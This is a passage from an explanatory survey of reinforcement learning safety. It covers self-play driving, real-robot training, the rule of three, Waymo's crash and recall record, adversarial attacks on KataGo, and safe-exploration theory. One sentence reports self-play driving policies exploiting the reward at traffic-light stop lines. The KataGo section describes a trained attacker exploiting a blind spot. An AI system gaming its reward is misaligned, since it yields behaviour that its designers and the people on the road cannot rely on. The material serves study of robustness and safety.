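Later work disagrees about how much scale achieves by itself. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that performance rose in proportion to training experience, and that policies trained in simulation could drive from real camera images after light adaptation of their perception. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested what happens when the other drivers change. The researchers trained policies by self-play for 100 billion steps, then measured how often they caused collisions among self-play policies and among cars following the Intelligent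 Driver Model, a simple formula for keeping a distance from the car in front. More training did not close the gap in collision rates between the two settings. This is evidence against relying on scale alone, but not against Gigaflow, whose varied rewards the study recommends as a remedy.

A team that hopes to put a self-play policy on the streets of Tartu, in Estonia, built on Gigaflow's ideas but fell short of its results. According to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), the policies nearly always turned from the correct lane and crossed intersections without collisions in scenarios built to test this. But they ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at the stop lines of traffic lights and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. Self-play naturally produces the last fault, because a copy with the same habits will usually make room. *SPACeR* (2025) raises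 the same concern about self-play in general, since a policy that maximises reward among its copies may behave in ways that human drivers can't predict. It addresses this by adding a reward for driving like a person, which means going back to human data.

### Hours of practice on real robots

Sample efficiency still matters for real robot arms, which can't practise for 42 years in an hour. They also wear out, break things and need someone to put objects back between attempts. *RL-100* (2025) describes naively training a policy on real hardware as risky and inefficient. Its method starts with a policy that imitates human demonstrations and uses reinforcement learning on the robot only to improve that policy.

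Researchers often compare new methods with HIL-SERL, a 2024 system in which a person watches the robot practise and takes over when it goes wrong. The person's corrections become training data. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) compared its method with HIL-SERL after 160 minutes of training, with large random changes to the setup and 20 test episodes per task.

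| Task | HIL-SERL | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place a tennis ball | 60% | 80% |
| Pick and place a banana | 60% | 90% |
| Reset a pot | 0% | 55% |
| Move blocks (in simulation) | 25% | 95% |

*WorldSample* (2026) adds transitions generated by a learned model of the world to the robot's own experience. It reports an average success rate of 82 per cent over five real tasks, against 56 per cent for HIL-SERL. On the hardest task, *WorldSample*'s success rate was only 42 per cent.

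Less than three hours of practice is very little by the standards of the worst-case theory. The robots need so little because people supply much of what they would otherwise have to discover. Demonstrations show them where the reward is, and corrections prevent many mistakes, much as a mentor does in the theory of asking for help. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents AutoSERL, a system that reduces this dependence. It needs a single demonstration and intervenes automatically when the robot strays, less often as training goes on. However, the experimenters compared its training speed with that of its rivals on tasks without random variation. A success rate applies only to the range of conditions tested, and a task is easier when the object is always in the same place.

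### The effective horizon

Deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks to represent policies or values, works very well in some environments and fails in others. Worst-case theory does not explain the difference. In *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023), Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan looked for a measure that does.

They start from a deliberately simple algorithm for deterministic environments, where the same actions always have the same results. At each decision, the algorithm

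1. tries every possible sequence of the next k actions,
2. finishes each episode with random actions, and repeats this m times per sequence,
3. averages the total rewards, and
4. commits to the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next decision.

With A actions to choose from, this takes Aᵏ · m episodes per decision, which equals A raised to the power k + log_A(m). The effective horizon is the smallest such exponent for which the algorithm finds an optimal policy at least half the time.

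A deterministic version of the driving task could have 50 steps with five possible actions at each. If the algorithm succeeds when it looks one action ahead and repeats each test 25 times, the effective horizon is 1 + log₅(25) = 3. The algorithm then needs 5³ = 125 episodes per decision, or 6,250 for all 50 steps, although there are about 10³⁵ possible action sequences.

This approach works if random driving shows which action is better. For example, when a car is close behind another vehicle, braking earns more reward on average than accelerating, even if every later action is random. The approach fails if reward comes only after one exact sequence of twenty actions, because every first action looks equally worthless. The effective horizon is then close to twenty.

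To test the measure, Laidlaw and his co-authors built BRIDGE, a collection of 155 deterministic MDPs from Atari games, Procgen games and small grid worlds. They computed every state and transition in each MDP so they could calculate the theoretical bounds exactly. They then compared these bounds with the number of steps that two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, needed in practice. Bounds based on the effective horizon matched the results better than earlier bounds on all four accuracy metrics. PPO and DQN tended to succeed where the best action under random play was also the best action under optimal play.

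In two of the games, the worst-case bound is far from how PPO and DQN performed. In a version of Q\*bert with 20 decisions and six actions, a brute-force search through half of all possible sequences takes 3.7 × 10¹⁶ steps. PPO needed 575,000 and DQN needed 295,000. In a version of Skiing with 10 decisions and three actions, the same search takes only 295,000 steps, but DQN needed 3.6 million and PPO had not succeeded after 5 million. Critics who call worst-case bounds too pessimistic are right about Q\*bert, but popular algorithms can also do worse than the bound for brute-force search.

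A follow-up paper, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), extended the idea to environments with random outcomes. Its algorithm explores at random, fits a function to the results and uses that function to look a few steps ahead. Where this algorithm did well, PPO and DQN usually did too.

The effective horizon is more useful for explaining why training succeeded than for predicting whether it will. Calculating it exactly requires knowing the optimal policy, which a designer with a new problem doesn't know. It also measures how easily a learner finds high reward when it can take random actions without limit, which is possible only where crashes do no harm. A short effective horizon is therefore a reason to expect training in a simulator to succeed, but testing is still needed to determine whether the trained system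 is safe on a road.

### No failures in n trials

Suppose a system fails with an unknown probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very nearly e^(−pn). A tester who has seen no failures can reject every value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The borderline value satisfies

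e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, and p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if a system completes n trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. It therefore takes 300 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 per cent, and three million to show that it is below one in a million.

Robot experiments are far smaller. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports success rates of 100 per cent on four tasks, with 10 test episodes per task. The approximation is rough for so few trials, but by the exact formula the failure rate on each task could still be as high as 26 per cent. A robot that succeeds in 19 of 20 episodes, like the one that moved blocks in simulation, could fail up to 22 per cent of the time. These tests can show that one method learns faster than another, but they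 provide very little evidence about whether a robot could work unsupervised.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car does no worse, a fleet would have to cover 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years. If one person dies, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety by test driving alone before putting them into use.

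The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions in which people will use the system, that the system stays the same, and that one failure does not make another more likely. A fleet of cars with identical software can easily break the last assumption, because a situation that confuses one car may confuse every car that arrives after it.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in American cities, has now driven about as many miles as Kalra and Paddock had in mind. In September 2026, it reported more than 270 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June. Its driving system is not purely a product of reinforcement learning, since it also depends on detailed maps, limits on where and when the cars may drive, and remote staff who can help a car in difficulty. Its record is therefore evidence about large-scale testing, and only indirectly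 about any method of learning.

Waymo's safety page gives a more detailed comparison with human drivers for the 220.6 million miles up to March 2026. The human figures come from police reports in the same areas, weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 |
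| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 |

At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 50 crashes with a serious injury or a death over this distance, and it had about three. Although three is a small number, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit is about 0.035 crashes per million miles, less than a sixth of the human rate, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. Waymo counts them together with serious injuries, and 270 million miles would fall just short of the rule-of-three requirement even if nobody had died. Serious-injury crashes are about twenty times as common as road deaths, so it takes far fewer miles to reach a clear conclusion about them. Extending that conclusion to deaths means assuming that whatever prevents the injuries also prevents the deaths.

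The comparison has other limits. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and the cities involved get no significant snow. Waymo selected and analysed the data itself, although the crash reports are public and peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. It corrects the human figure for injuries not reported to the police, but doesn't correct the figures for serious injuries or airbags, so those two rows probably make human drivers look slightly better than they are. The improvement also varies by type of crash, with injury crashes between vehicles at intersections 96 per cent below the benchmark and front-to-rear injury crashes only 48 per cent below.

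### What the recalls add

Recall reports describe failures that hardly affect these averages. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes an empty car that came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted driving at times and places where faster roads were more likely to flood, and it was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. The temporary remedy limits the car from outside the driving policy, so even a company with hundreds of millions of miles of experience sometimes relies on the control engineers' approach.

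A second recall, of 3,871 vehicles, concerned construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in which cars drove into them. In six cases, in Phoenix in April, cars drove past ramp closure signs. In the other seven, in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. All 13 cases fell on three dates, which shows that failures in a fleet can be far from independent.

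Waymo began returning its driverless cars to freeways on 25 June and had updated the software on all of them by 29 June. On 5 November, three of the cars entered a construction zone on a Californian freeway, according to Kelety's (2026) Associated Press report, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. The department noted that the new incidents came after corrective action for the May incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then filed another recall over closed freeway lanes.

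NHTSA has also questioned whether an earlier Waymo update worked. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its lights were still flashing. All the affected cars already had new software when Waymo filed the report. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the remedy, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

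Supporters of testing can reasonably see the recalls as part of the method. A company can find a fault in one car and correct it in thousands within weeks, which nobody can do with human drivers. Waymo said that the closed-lane incidents behind its latest recall involved no collisions or injuries, but that also means they don't appear in its crash rates. Crashes per mile don't measure how often a car enters a closed lane and happens to miss the workers there. To measure that, testers have to count encounters with closed lanes. By the rule of three, they need 3,000 encounters without an error to show that a car goes wrong less than once in a thousand.

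### Which miles still count

The rule of three applies to a system that stays the same, and strictly speaking, every software update creates a new policy. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. If only the miles since the latest update counted, Waymo would need to drive for more than sixteen months at that pace, with no updates and no deaths, to reach 275 million. It would be unable to correct known faults while collecting the evidence.

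The problem is much smaller for serious injuries. With a human rate of 0.23 per million miles, only 13 million miles without a serious-injury crash are needed, and the fleet drives that far in less than four weeks. At its past rate of such crashes, Waymo would have about an 84 per cent chance of covering that distance without one.

Developers cannot tell from mileage alone how much of an old driving record applies to a new software version or a new kind of road. An update that improves the recognition of traffic cones probably leaves most other driving unchanged, so discarding all the earlier miles is too strict. But counting all of them is too generous if the update also changes how the system prioritizes hazards, since that can affect behaviour far from any construction zone. Developers can replay old situations in a simulator to see where the new version acts differently, but then their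 confidence depends on the simulator again. A similar problem arises when a service expands with the same software, because miles on city streets provide little evidence about driving on freeways.

### Superhuman programs that lose at Go

KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program plays Go badly by ordinary standards, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

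The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's own stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. More computing time is not a reliable defence, since Wang and colleagues could still beat versions that examined up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and used it without computer help to beat several superhuman programs.

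No ordinary test would have predicted this. Suppose KataGo had played 10,000 games against normal opponents without losing one through such a ring. By the rule of three, we would correctly put the rate of these losses against normal opponents below 0.03 per cent. That rate does not apply to games against the attacker, because the attacker changes which positions occur. Similarly, a strong average record does not bound the worst case.

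Road traffic is less hostile than a Go match, because nobody trains other drivers over millions of attempts to find a manoeuvre that confuses a particular car. Average performance under ordinary conditions is therefore more informative for a taxi than for a Go program. This argument for large-scale testing is much weaker for a software agent that reads messages from strangers, because some of those strangers have a reason to look for its weaknesses. Even without an opponent, cars can meet the same unusual situation repeatedly, as they did when seven of them drove through the same kind of cones on one day.

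KataGo's developer tried to remove the weakness by adding positions from the attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results. A newly trained attacker still won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version, using the same general method. The developer then added positions from that attack, and the researchers trained another attacker, which built a larger ring of a different shape. It won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. These win rates are lower than the original one, which suggests that the training left fewer ways to attack. But a tester who replayed only the attacks already in the training data could have concluded that each new version was secure.

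## How much must be known before a learner can explore safely

A learner in a simulator can crash as often as it needs to, but on a real road or in a clinic, trying an uncertain action may hurt someone. The Heaven or Hell problem, in which two worlds are indistinguishable, shows that no algorithm can always prevent such harm. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally that nobody can certify any policy as safe without assumptions about how the system behaves.

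Every guarantee of safe exploration depends on some prior knowledge. That knowledge can come from a mentor who answers the learner's questions, or from a model of the machine built into a fixed safety filter. Other methods start with less, such as one policy that is already safe or a bound on how abruptly the system can change. A learner that starts with less knowledge needs more data or has a guarantee that covers less.

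### A limit on average cost

Most of the theory uses the constrained MDP, in which every step has a cost as well as a reward. In the driving task, suppose a step costs 1 if the car is dangerously close to the vehicle ahead without touching it. The car may spend 5 of its 50 steps there on average. The learner has to

maximise the expected total reward, subject to: expected total cost ≤ b,

with b = 5. The slack, ζ, is the distance between the limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. On a quiet road, a car that hangs back never gets close, so ζ = 5. On a busy road other drivers keep cutting in, and even the most careful policy might average 4.5 close steps, which leaves ζ = 0.5.

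Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the finished policy may exceed the limit by up to ε, the same amount by which its reward may fall short. Under strict feasibility, it may not exceed the limit at all. They worked with an ideal simulator that can be set to any state. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, extended the results to a learner that has to reach each state by acting. Up to constants and logarithms, the numbers of episodes are

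relaxed: SAH³/ε², strict: SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²).

The relaxed rate is the same as for learning without any constraint. With ε = 0.5, it gives 2.5 billion episodes for the driving task, and the finished policy may average 5.5 close steps instead of 5. The strict rate gives 250 billion episodes on the quiet road and 25 trillion on the busy one, where the slack is ten times smaller and therefore requires a hundred times the data.

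The factor 1/ζ² comes from the precision that the strict limit demands.

1. The learner can only estimate what a policy costs. To be confident of staying below 5, it has to aim for a lower limit, 5 − Δ, and estimate costs to within about Δ.
2. A lower limit reduces the reward. One way to meet it is to toss a weighted coin before each episode and, with probability p, drive by the most careful policy instead of the best one. If the best policy is exactly at the limit, this reduces the average cost by pζ, so p has to be Δ/ζ. The car loses at most pH = ΔH/ζ in reward.
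3. To keep this loss below ε/2, the learner has to choose Δ = εζ/(2H). That is 0.025 steps on the quiet road and 0.0025 on the busy one.
4. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the precision. Putting Δ in place of ε in SAH³/ε² gives the strict rate, apart from a factor of 4.

Vaswani and his co-authors also prove a matching lower bound. In their hardest cases, a tiny error in the estimated cost makes the best policy look forbidden, and the policies that still look permitted are much worse. No algorithm can avoid the factor 1/ζ² in these cases, even with a perfect simulator. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a strict upper bound with the same dependence on ε and ζ for problems where the objective is long-run average reward.

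Even the strict version limits only the average number of close steps per episode. A car that keeps its distance in nine episodes out of ten and tailgates throughout the tenth averages 5 close steps, so it meets the limit. Similarly, each algorithm returns a random mixture of many policies, some of which may break the limit as long as the average stays within it. An average is a reasonable way to control close following, where the risk builds up over time, but a poor way to control collisions.

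"Strict" also applies only to the finished policy. During training, Liu's algorithm subtracts a bonus from the estimated cost of rarely tried actions, so an untried manoeuvre looks both rewarding and safe. In the relaxed version, the bound allows a net total of up to 1.25 billion close steps above the limit over the 2.5 billion episodes, with careful episodes cancelling dangerous ones. In the strict version the net total is zero, but early episodes can still exceed the limit if later ones stay below it.

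### Starting from a policy that is already safe

Researchers who want every training episode to stay within the limit usually assume that the designer can supply a safe baseline policy. Its expected cost, c⁰, must be below b, and the designer must know c⁰. This is a modest requirement for the driving task. Costs per episode lie between 0 and 50, so about 3,750 test episodes, or 26 hours of driving, are enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the baseline's true average cost is at most 1 above the measured average.

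The learner then adds a pessimistic margin to every estimated cost and uses a policy only if its cost, with the margin included, is within the limit. At first, it has almost no information about actions that the baseline doesn't take, so it has to allow for the maximum cost of 50.

The car can still experiment, because the limit applies to an average. If the baseline on the quiet road never gets close to another vehicle, the car can follow an entirely unknown policy in one episode out of ten, since 0.1 × 50 = 5. On the busy road, where the baseline already averages 4.5, it can do so in only about one episode in ninety. The closer the baseline is to the limit, the fewer risky trials the car can run and the more slowly it learns.

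DOPE, a 2022 algorithm by Bura and colleagues, keeps every training policy within the limit with high probability. According to Liu and colleagues, its regret after K episodes is about

√(S²AH⁶K) / (b − c⁰).

Dividing by K and requiring the average loss to be at most ε gives S²AH⁶/(ε²(b − c⁰)²) episodes. The table compares this with the two earlier rates for the driving task, assuming the baseline is the most careful policy possible, so b − c⁰ equals the slack.

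| Requirement | Quiet road (slack 5) | Busy road (slack 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished policy at most 0.5 above the limit | 2.5 billion episodes | 2.5 billion |
| Finished policy within the limit | 250 billion | 25 trillion |
| Every training policy within the limit | 1.25 × 10¹⁶ | 1.25 × 10¹⁸ |

The last row is 50,000 times the one above it, but this overstates what safe training requires. Liu and his co-authors attribute part of the extra regret to a loose step in the proof. A 2025 successor, DOPE+, already saves a factor of the horizon, which is 50 in this task. The lower bound by Vaswani's group concerns the finished policy, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining difference is unavoidable.

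LB-SGD (2023), another algorithm with a safe start, uses no model of the environment, and its bound does not depend on the number of states. However, the bound includes a factor equal to the number of steps over which discounted rewards still matter, raised to the 22nd power, which for 50 steps is a 38-digit number.

### Growing a safe set

These rates depend on the number of states and don't assume that similar states behave alike. A machine with continuous speeds and positions has infinitely many states, but nearby ones usually behave alike. A learner that knows how much behaviour can differ between nearby states may start in a small safe region and extend it step by step.

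Suppose engineers want to find the highest speed from which a car can stop within 50 metres. They know that it needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s, and they assume that each additional metre per second adds at most 8 metres. The car therefore needs at most 50 metres from 15 m/s, so a test at that speed is safe. In the test it needs only 22.5 metres, and by the same calculation 18.4 m/s is now safe to test. The next tests are at 20.4, 21.5 and 22.0 m/s. After five tests the car is within half a metre per second of the true limit, 22.4 m/s, and has never overrun the 50 metres.

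If the engineers had assumed a maximum of 40 metres instead of 8, the car would have needed about thirty tests to get as close. But if the brakes overheat above 18 m/s and the stopping distance jumps, the assumption of 8 metres is wrong, and the test at 18.4 m/s may end in a crash. The engineers could not have predicted this from the first two measurements.

*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) applied the idea to controllers that keep a system near a target. The region of attraction is the set of states from which the controller brings the system back. The algorithm starts with an approximate model and learns the true region through experiments on the real system. With high probability, the system never leaves the region during these experiments.

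*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a reinforcement learning method in which the policy improves as the region grows. The designer supplies a safe initial policy and a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that must fall at every step for the system to return to its target. The algorithm then repeats four steps.

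1. It fits a Gaussian process to the data so far. This is a statistical model that gives a best estimate of what each action does, together with a standard deviation that is small near recorded data and larger elsewhere.
2. It finds the largest region in which the Lyapunov function falls even under the most pessimistic prediction that the model considers plausible.
3. It improves the policy within that limit.
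4. It collects new data where the model is uncertain, but only at points from which the system stays in the region.

As the standard deviations shrink, the pessimistic predictions get closer to the truth and the estimated region expands. Berkenkamp and his co-authors prove that, with high probability, this region always lies inside the true region of attraction and no experiment takes the system out of the true region.

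The proof requires the model to be calibrated, which means that its error is at most β standard deviations for all states and actions at once. In the version that Vignola and colleagues use,

β = B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(d/δ))),

where d is the number of state variables and γ measures how much the data so far could have taught the model. B is a bound on how large and how irregular the difference between the initial model and the real system can be. It corresponds to the 8 metres in the braking example, and the designer has to supply it. With B = 2, γ = 10, d = 2 and δ = 0.05, the model has to allow for errors of 7.4 standard deviations. If the right value of B was 10, it should have allowed for 15.4.

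The safe set can also stop growing too early. If a better way of driving is safe but every gradual route to it leads through dangerous behaviour, the learner never finds it. Optimality guarantees are therefore relative to the best behaviour the learner could reach safely from its starting point.

### Testing a policy in many possible worlds

Later algorithms apply the same principle to whole policies. ActSafe (As et al., 2024) first explores for a fixed number of episodes to reduce the model's uncertainty, then pursues reward. A policy should stay within the safety limit even in the worst environment consistent with the data. That worst case is generally too hard to compute, so practical versions approximate it and lose the original guarantee.

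Vignola and colleagues replace the worst case with a finite sample. Their algorithm, SBSRL, works as follows.

1. Before learning, it draws M possible versions of the environment from the Gaussian process.
2. Before each episode, it corrects every version wherever that version lies outside the range that the data still allow.
3. It looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose expected cost is below a slightly tightened limit in all M versions. The policy must also visit states where the model is still uncertain enough to make the episode informative.
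4. It runs this policy for one episode and adds the data to the model.
5. When no safe policy is informative enough, it stops exploring and returns the best safe policy.

The argument for safety is that if M is large enough, at least one version is very close to the real environment. A policy that is safe in every version is therefore safe in that one, and the tightened limit covers the remaining difference. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the algorithm runs has an expected cost within the limit. A second theorem is that exploration ends after finitely many episodes with a policy within ε of the best one the learner could reach safely.

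Both theorems need at least one policy that is safe, with some margin, in every environment that the designer considers possible at the start. This is exactly what the Heaven or Hell problem lacks. They also need the bound B, which determines how many versions the algorithm has to draw:

M ≈ ln(1/δ) · exp(d(B²/2 + φ)).

Here φ is a positive number that grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With two state variables, B = 3 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 24,000 versions even without φ. Including φ matters a great deal because the required closeness is so strict. For an episode of 50 steps with costs of at most 1 per step, random noise of 0.01 and an initial safety margin of 1, one version must match the true dynamics to within three millionths everywhere.

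The experiments with Gaussian processes used 30 versions. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the theory can require a large number, but report that far fewer were enough in practice. Their main tests used a faster sampling method that the theory does not cover, although the method from the proof was equally free of violations in a separate comparison.

In those main tests, the learner had to swing up a pendulum without spinning it too fast, and a pole on a cart without moving the cart too far. The cart task started with recorded data. Over five runs of each task, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the model's average prediction against the limit exceeded the limit in both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than ActSafe, because it could pursue reward whenever doing so was also informative.

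The team then tested a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a barrier of tyres. Its controller acts 60 times a second, and because of delays in the system, each decision had to take recent measurements into account, so the model had 45 inputs. Gaussian processes become too slow with so much data, so the researchers used five neural networks instead. None of the theorems applies to these networks.

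A safe but mediocre policy first collected 25,000 transitions, or about seven minutes of driving. The car then learned on its own for 75 episodes in each of three runs. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the budget allowed light contact with the tyres. SBSRL drove better than the initial policy and kept the cost within budget, while the version that relied on average predictions had more costly collisions. The published curves average the three runs, so they could hide a single run that went over budget.

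These results are good evidence that checking several models is safer than relying on one, but much weaker evidence for the theorem, because the experiments used too few versions or a different kind of model. Vignola and colleagues point out that the guarantee concerns expected cost, so individual runs can still exceed the limit.

### Moving the mistakes into training

A designer who has a simulator can let the learner make its mistakes there, but the simulator may not match the real task. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) assumes instead that the real task comes from the same distribution as many simulated ones. For example, the tasks might be the same road with different amounts of friction. In training, the learner may break the safety limit as often as it likes. On the real task, which it has not seen before, every policy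 it runs must be safe.

Training produces a list of tasks that together resemble nearly everything in the distribution, with a good policy for each. It also produces one cautious policy that is safe in all of them by a margin ξ. On the real task, the learner proceeds like this:

1. It picks the policy on its list with the highest predicted reward, as the candidate.
2. It begins with the cautious policy alone, then gives the candidate a small share of the episodes. With ξ = 5 and a discount under which about 50 steps matter, the first share is at most about 5 per cent.
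3. It compares the average reward and cost with what training predicted for this mixture. If either differs by more than chance would explain, it discards the candidate and moves on to the next.
4. If the predictions hold up, it increases the candidate's share, which eventually approaches 100 per cent.

The cautious policy's margin pays for the first trials of each candidate, much as the slack does for a learner with a safe baseline. Up to logarithms, the number of samples from the real task is

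C / (ξ²ε²(1 − γ)⁵),

where γ is the discount factor and C is the number of tasks needed to represent the distribution. Ni and Kamgarpour prove a matching lower bound, so the dependence on ξ is unavoidable here too. The best bound for a learner without such training has S²A/(1 − γ) in place of C.

Training therefore helps only if C is small, and C depends heavily on how many quantities can vary between tasks. Two tasks count as alike only if they differ by less than about ξε(1 − γ)³, which is 0.00002 for ξ = 5, ε = 0.5 and a discount under which 50 steps matter. If tasks differ in one quantity, such as friction, that is spread evenly between 0 and 1, C is about 50,000. For a problem with 1,000 states and 5 actions, S²A/(1 − γ) is 250 million, so training reduces the amount of real data by a factor of 5,000. If two quantities vary independently, C rises to 2.5 billion, and the bound is ten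 times larger than the bound for learning without training.

The guarantee also requires a very large amount of simulation. It holds with probability 1 − 26δ − 9δ ln C. For that probability to reach 95 per cent when C = 50,000, δ has to be about 0.0004, and the algorithm then starts by drawing nearly 400 million training tasks.

Ni and Kamgarpour tested their method on a 7 by 7 grid, where an agent had to reach a goal while limiting its time in dangerous cells. The tasks differed in how often noise changed the agent's moves. On ten new tasks, their method and three others all stayed safe, and theirs had about half the regret of the best of the other three. A cautious policy was easy to find here, because a policy that is safe on the noisiest grid is safe on all the others.

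Real tasks don't always have a worst case of this kind. Braking early is safe on both dry and icy roads, but a car that hasn't yet determined whether it is in Britain or France has no policy for driving on a two-way road that is safe in both countries. It has to find out which side to drive on before it sets off, and the theorem doesn't cover this case.

### Which assumptions can be checked

A tester can measure some of this prior knowledge directly. Running a baseline shows its average cost. Vaswani and colleagues show that a learner can estimate the slack ζ to within a factor of two, using a number of simulator samples that grows with 1/ζ². Neither measurement requires the designer to guess how the system behaves in untried situations.

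Calibration is harder to check. Engineers can set aside some of the race car's 25,000 recorded transitions, predict them from the rest, and count how often the outcome falls outside the predicted range. But this tests the model only where the cautious policy drove. Safe exploration depends on the model's predictions just beyond that region, and the recorded data provide little evidence of how accurate those are.

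Data can refute an assumption about smoothness but cannot confirm it. In the braking example, the stopping distances from 10 and 15 m/s differ by 12.5 metres, so the maximum rate of increase must be at least 2.5 metres for each additional m/s, but these two measurements do not show that it stays below 8 at higher speeds. The same is true of B, since any finite set of measurements fits both a smooth system and one with a sudden jump between or beyond the measured points. An upper bound has to come from knowledge other than the data. Physics provides one for the mass of a car or the force of its motor, but no comparable law exists for how a pedestrian reacts to a new manoeuvre or a patient to an untested dose.

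Each expansion of a safe set tests the assumption a little further out. If the model has predicted the result correctly at every previous boundary, engineers have some reason to trust it at the next one. But this evidence is inductive, and it is weakest for the abrupt changes that cause the most trouble, such as overheating brakes or a patch of ice.

Engineers could test the algorithm's safety judgments directly by letting it expand its safe set on many inexpensive model cars, under varied conditions, and counting how often a step that it judged safe turned out not to be. By the rule of three, 300 independent expansions without a failure would show that fewer than 1 per cent go wrong. The race car experiment had only 225 learning episodes, many of which were probably not expansions, and episodes within one run are not independent. A larger experiment is affordable with model cars, which do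 little damage when they bump into tyres. A clinic can't do the same with patients, so the bound on how sharply the response to a dose can change would have to come from physiology or earlier patients' records.

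## Whether a guarantee survives a change of distribution

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded data, with no new trials. It is attractive where exploration is dangerous, because training harms nobody. But its guarantees depend on how well the data match the situations the policy will meet in use. Patient records, for example, show what happened under the treatments doctors chose. A new policy would choose differently, so it would bring patients into conditions the records rarely contain.

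This kind of mismatch, called distribution shift, can come from a change in the policy or in the world. If a car learns from recordings of cautious drivers and then overtakes more often than they did, the road is the same but the car meets situations that aren't in the recordings. If it starts to snow, the car may drive as before and still get different results. More recordings, with more overtaking in them, would help with the change in policy, but recordings from dry roads can't show how a car brakes on snow, however many there are.

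### Coverage

The usual measure of a change of policy is the concentrability coefficient. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, describe it informally as the largest value, over all states s and actions a, of

(probability that the new policy visits s and takes a) / (probability of s and a in the data).

Suppose the new policy overtakes a lorry in 10 per cent of episodes, and the recorded drivers did so in 0.1 per cent, a ratio of 100. If the learner needs 400 observations of overtaking to judge it accurately, it needs 4,000 episodes collected by the new policy or 400,000 from the recorded drivers. The amount of data required grows in proportion to the ratio. If the drivers never overtook, the ratio is infinite and no number of recordings is enough.

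For problems with a finite number of states, Yin, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation*, give the best possible rate as H³SC/ε² episodes, up to constants and logarithms, where C is the concentrability coefficient of an optimal policy. In the driving task, with ε = 0.5, this comes to 500 million × C episodes. The learner therefore needs 2.5 billion episodes at C = 5, the same as a learner that explores for itself, and 50 billion at C = 100.

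This rate requires the data to cover only what a good driver does. Other results require the data to cover every combination of state and action, and their rate is H³/(mε²), where m is the probability of the rarest combination. If that combination occurs once in a million episodes, the driving task needs 500 billion episodes, and some of the recorded drivers must have accelerated towards a stationary vehicle. The weaker requirement is better for safety.

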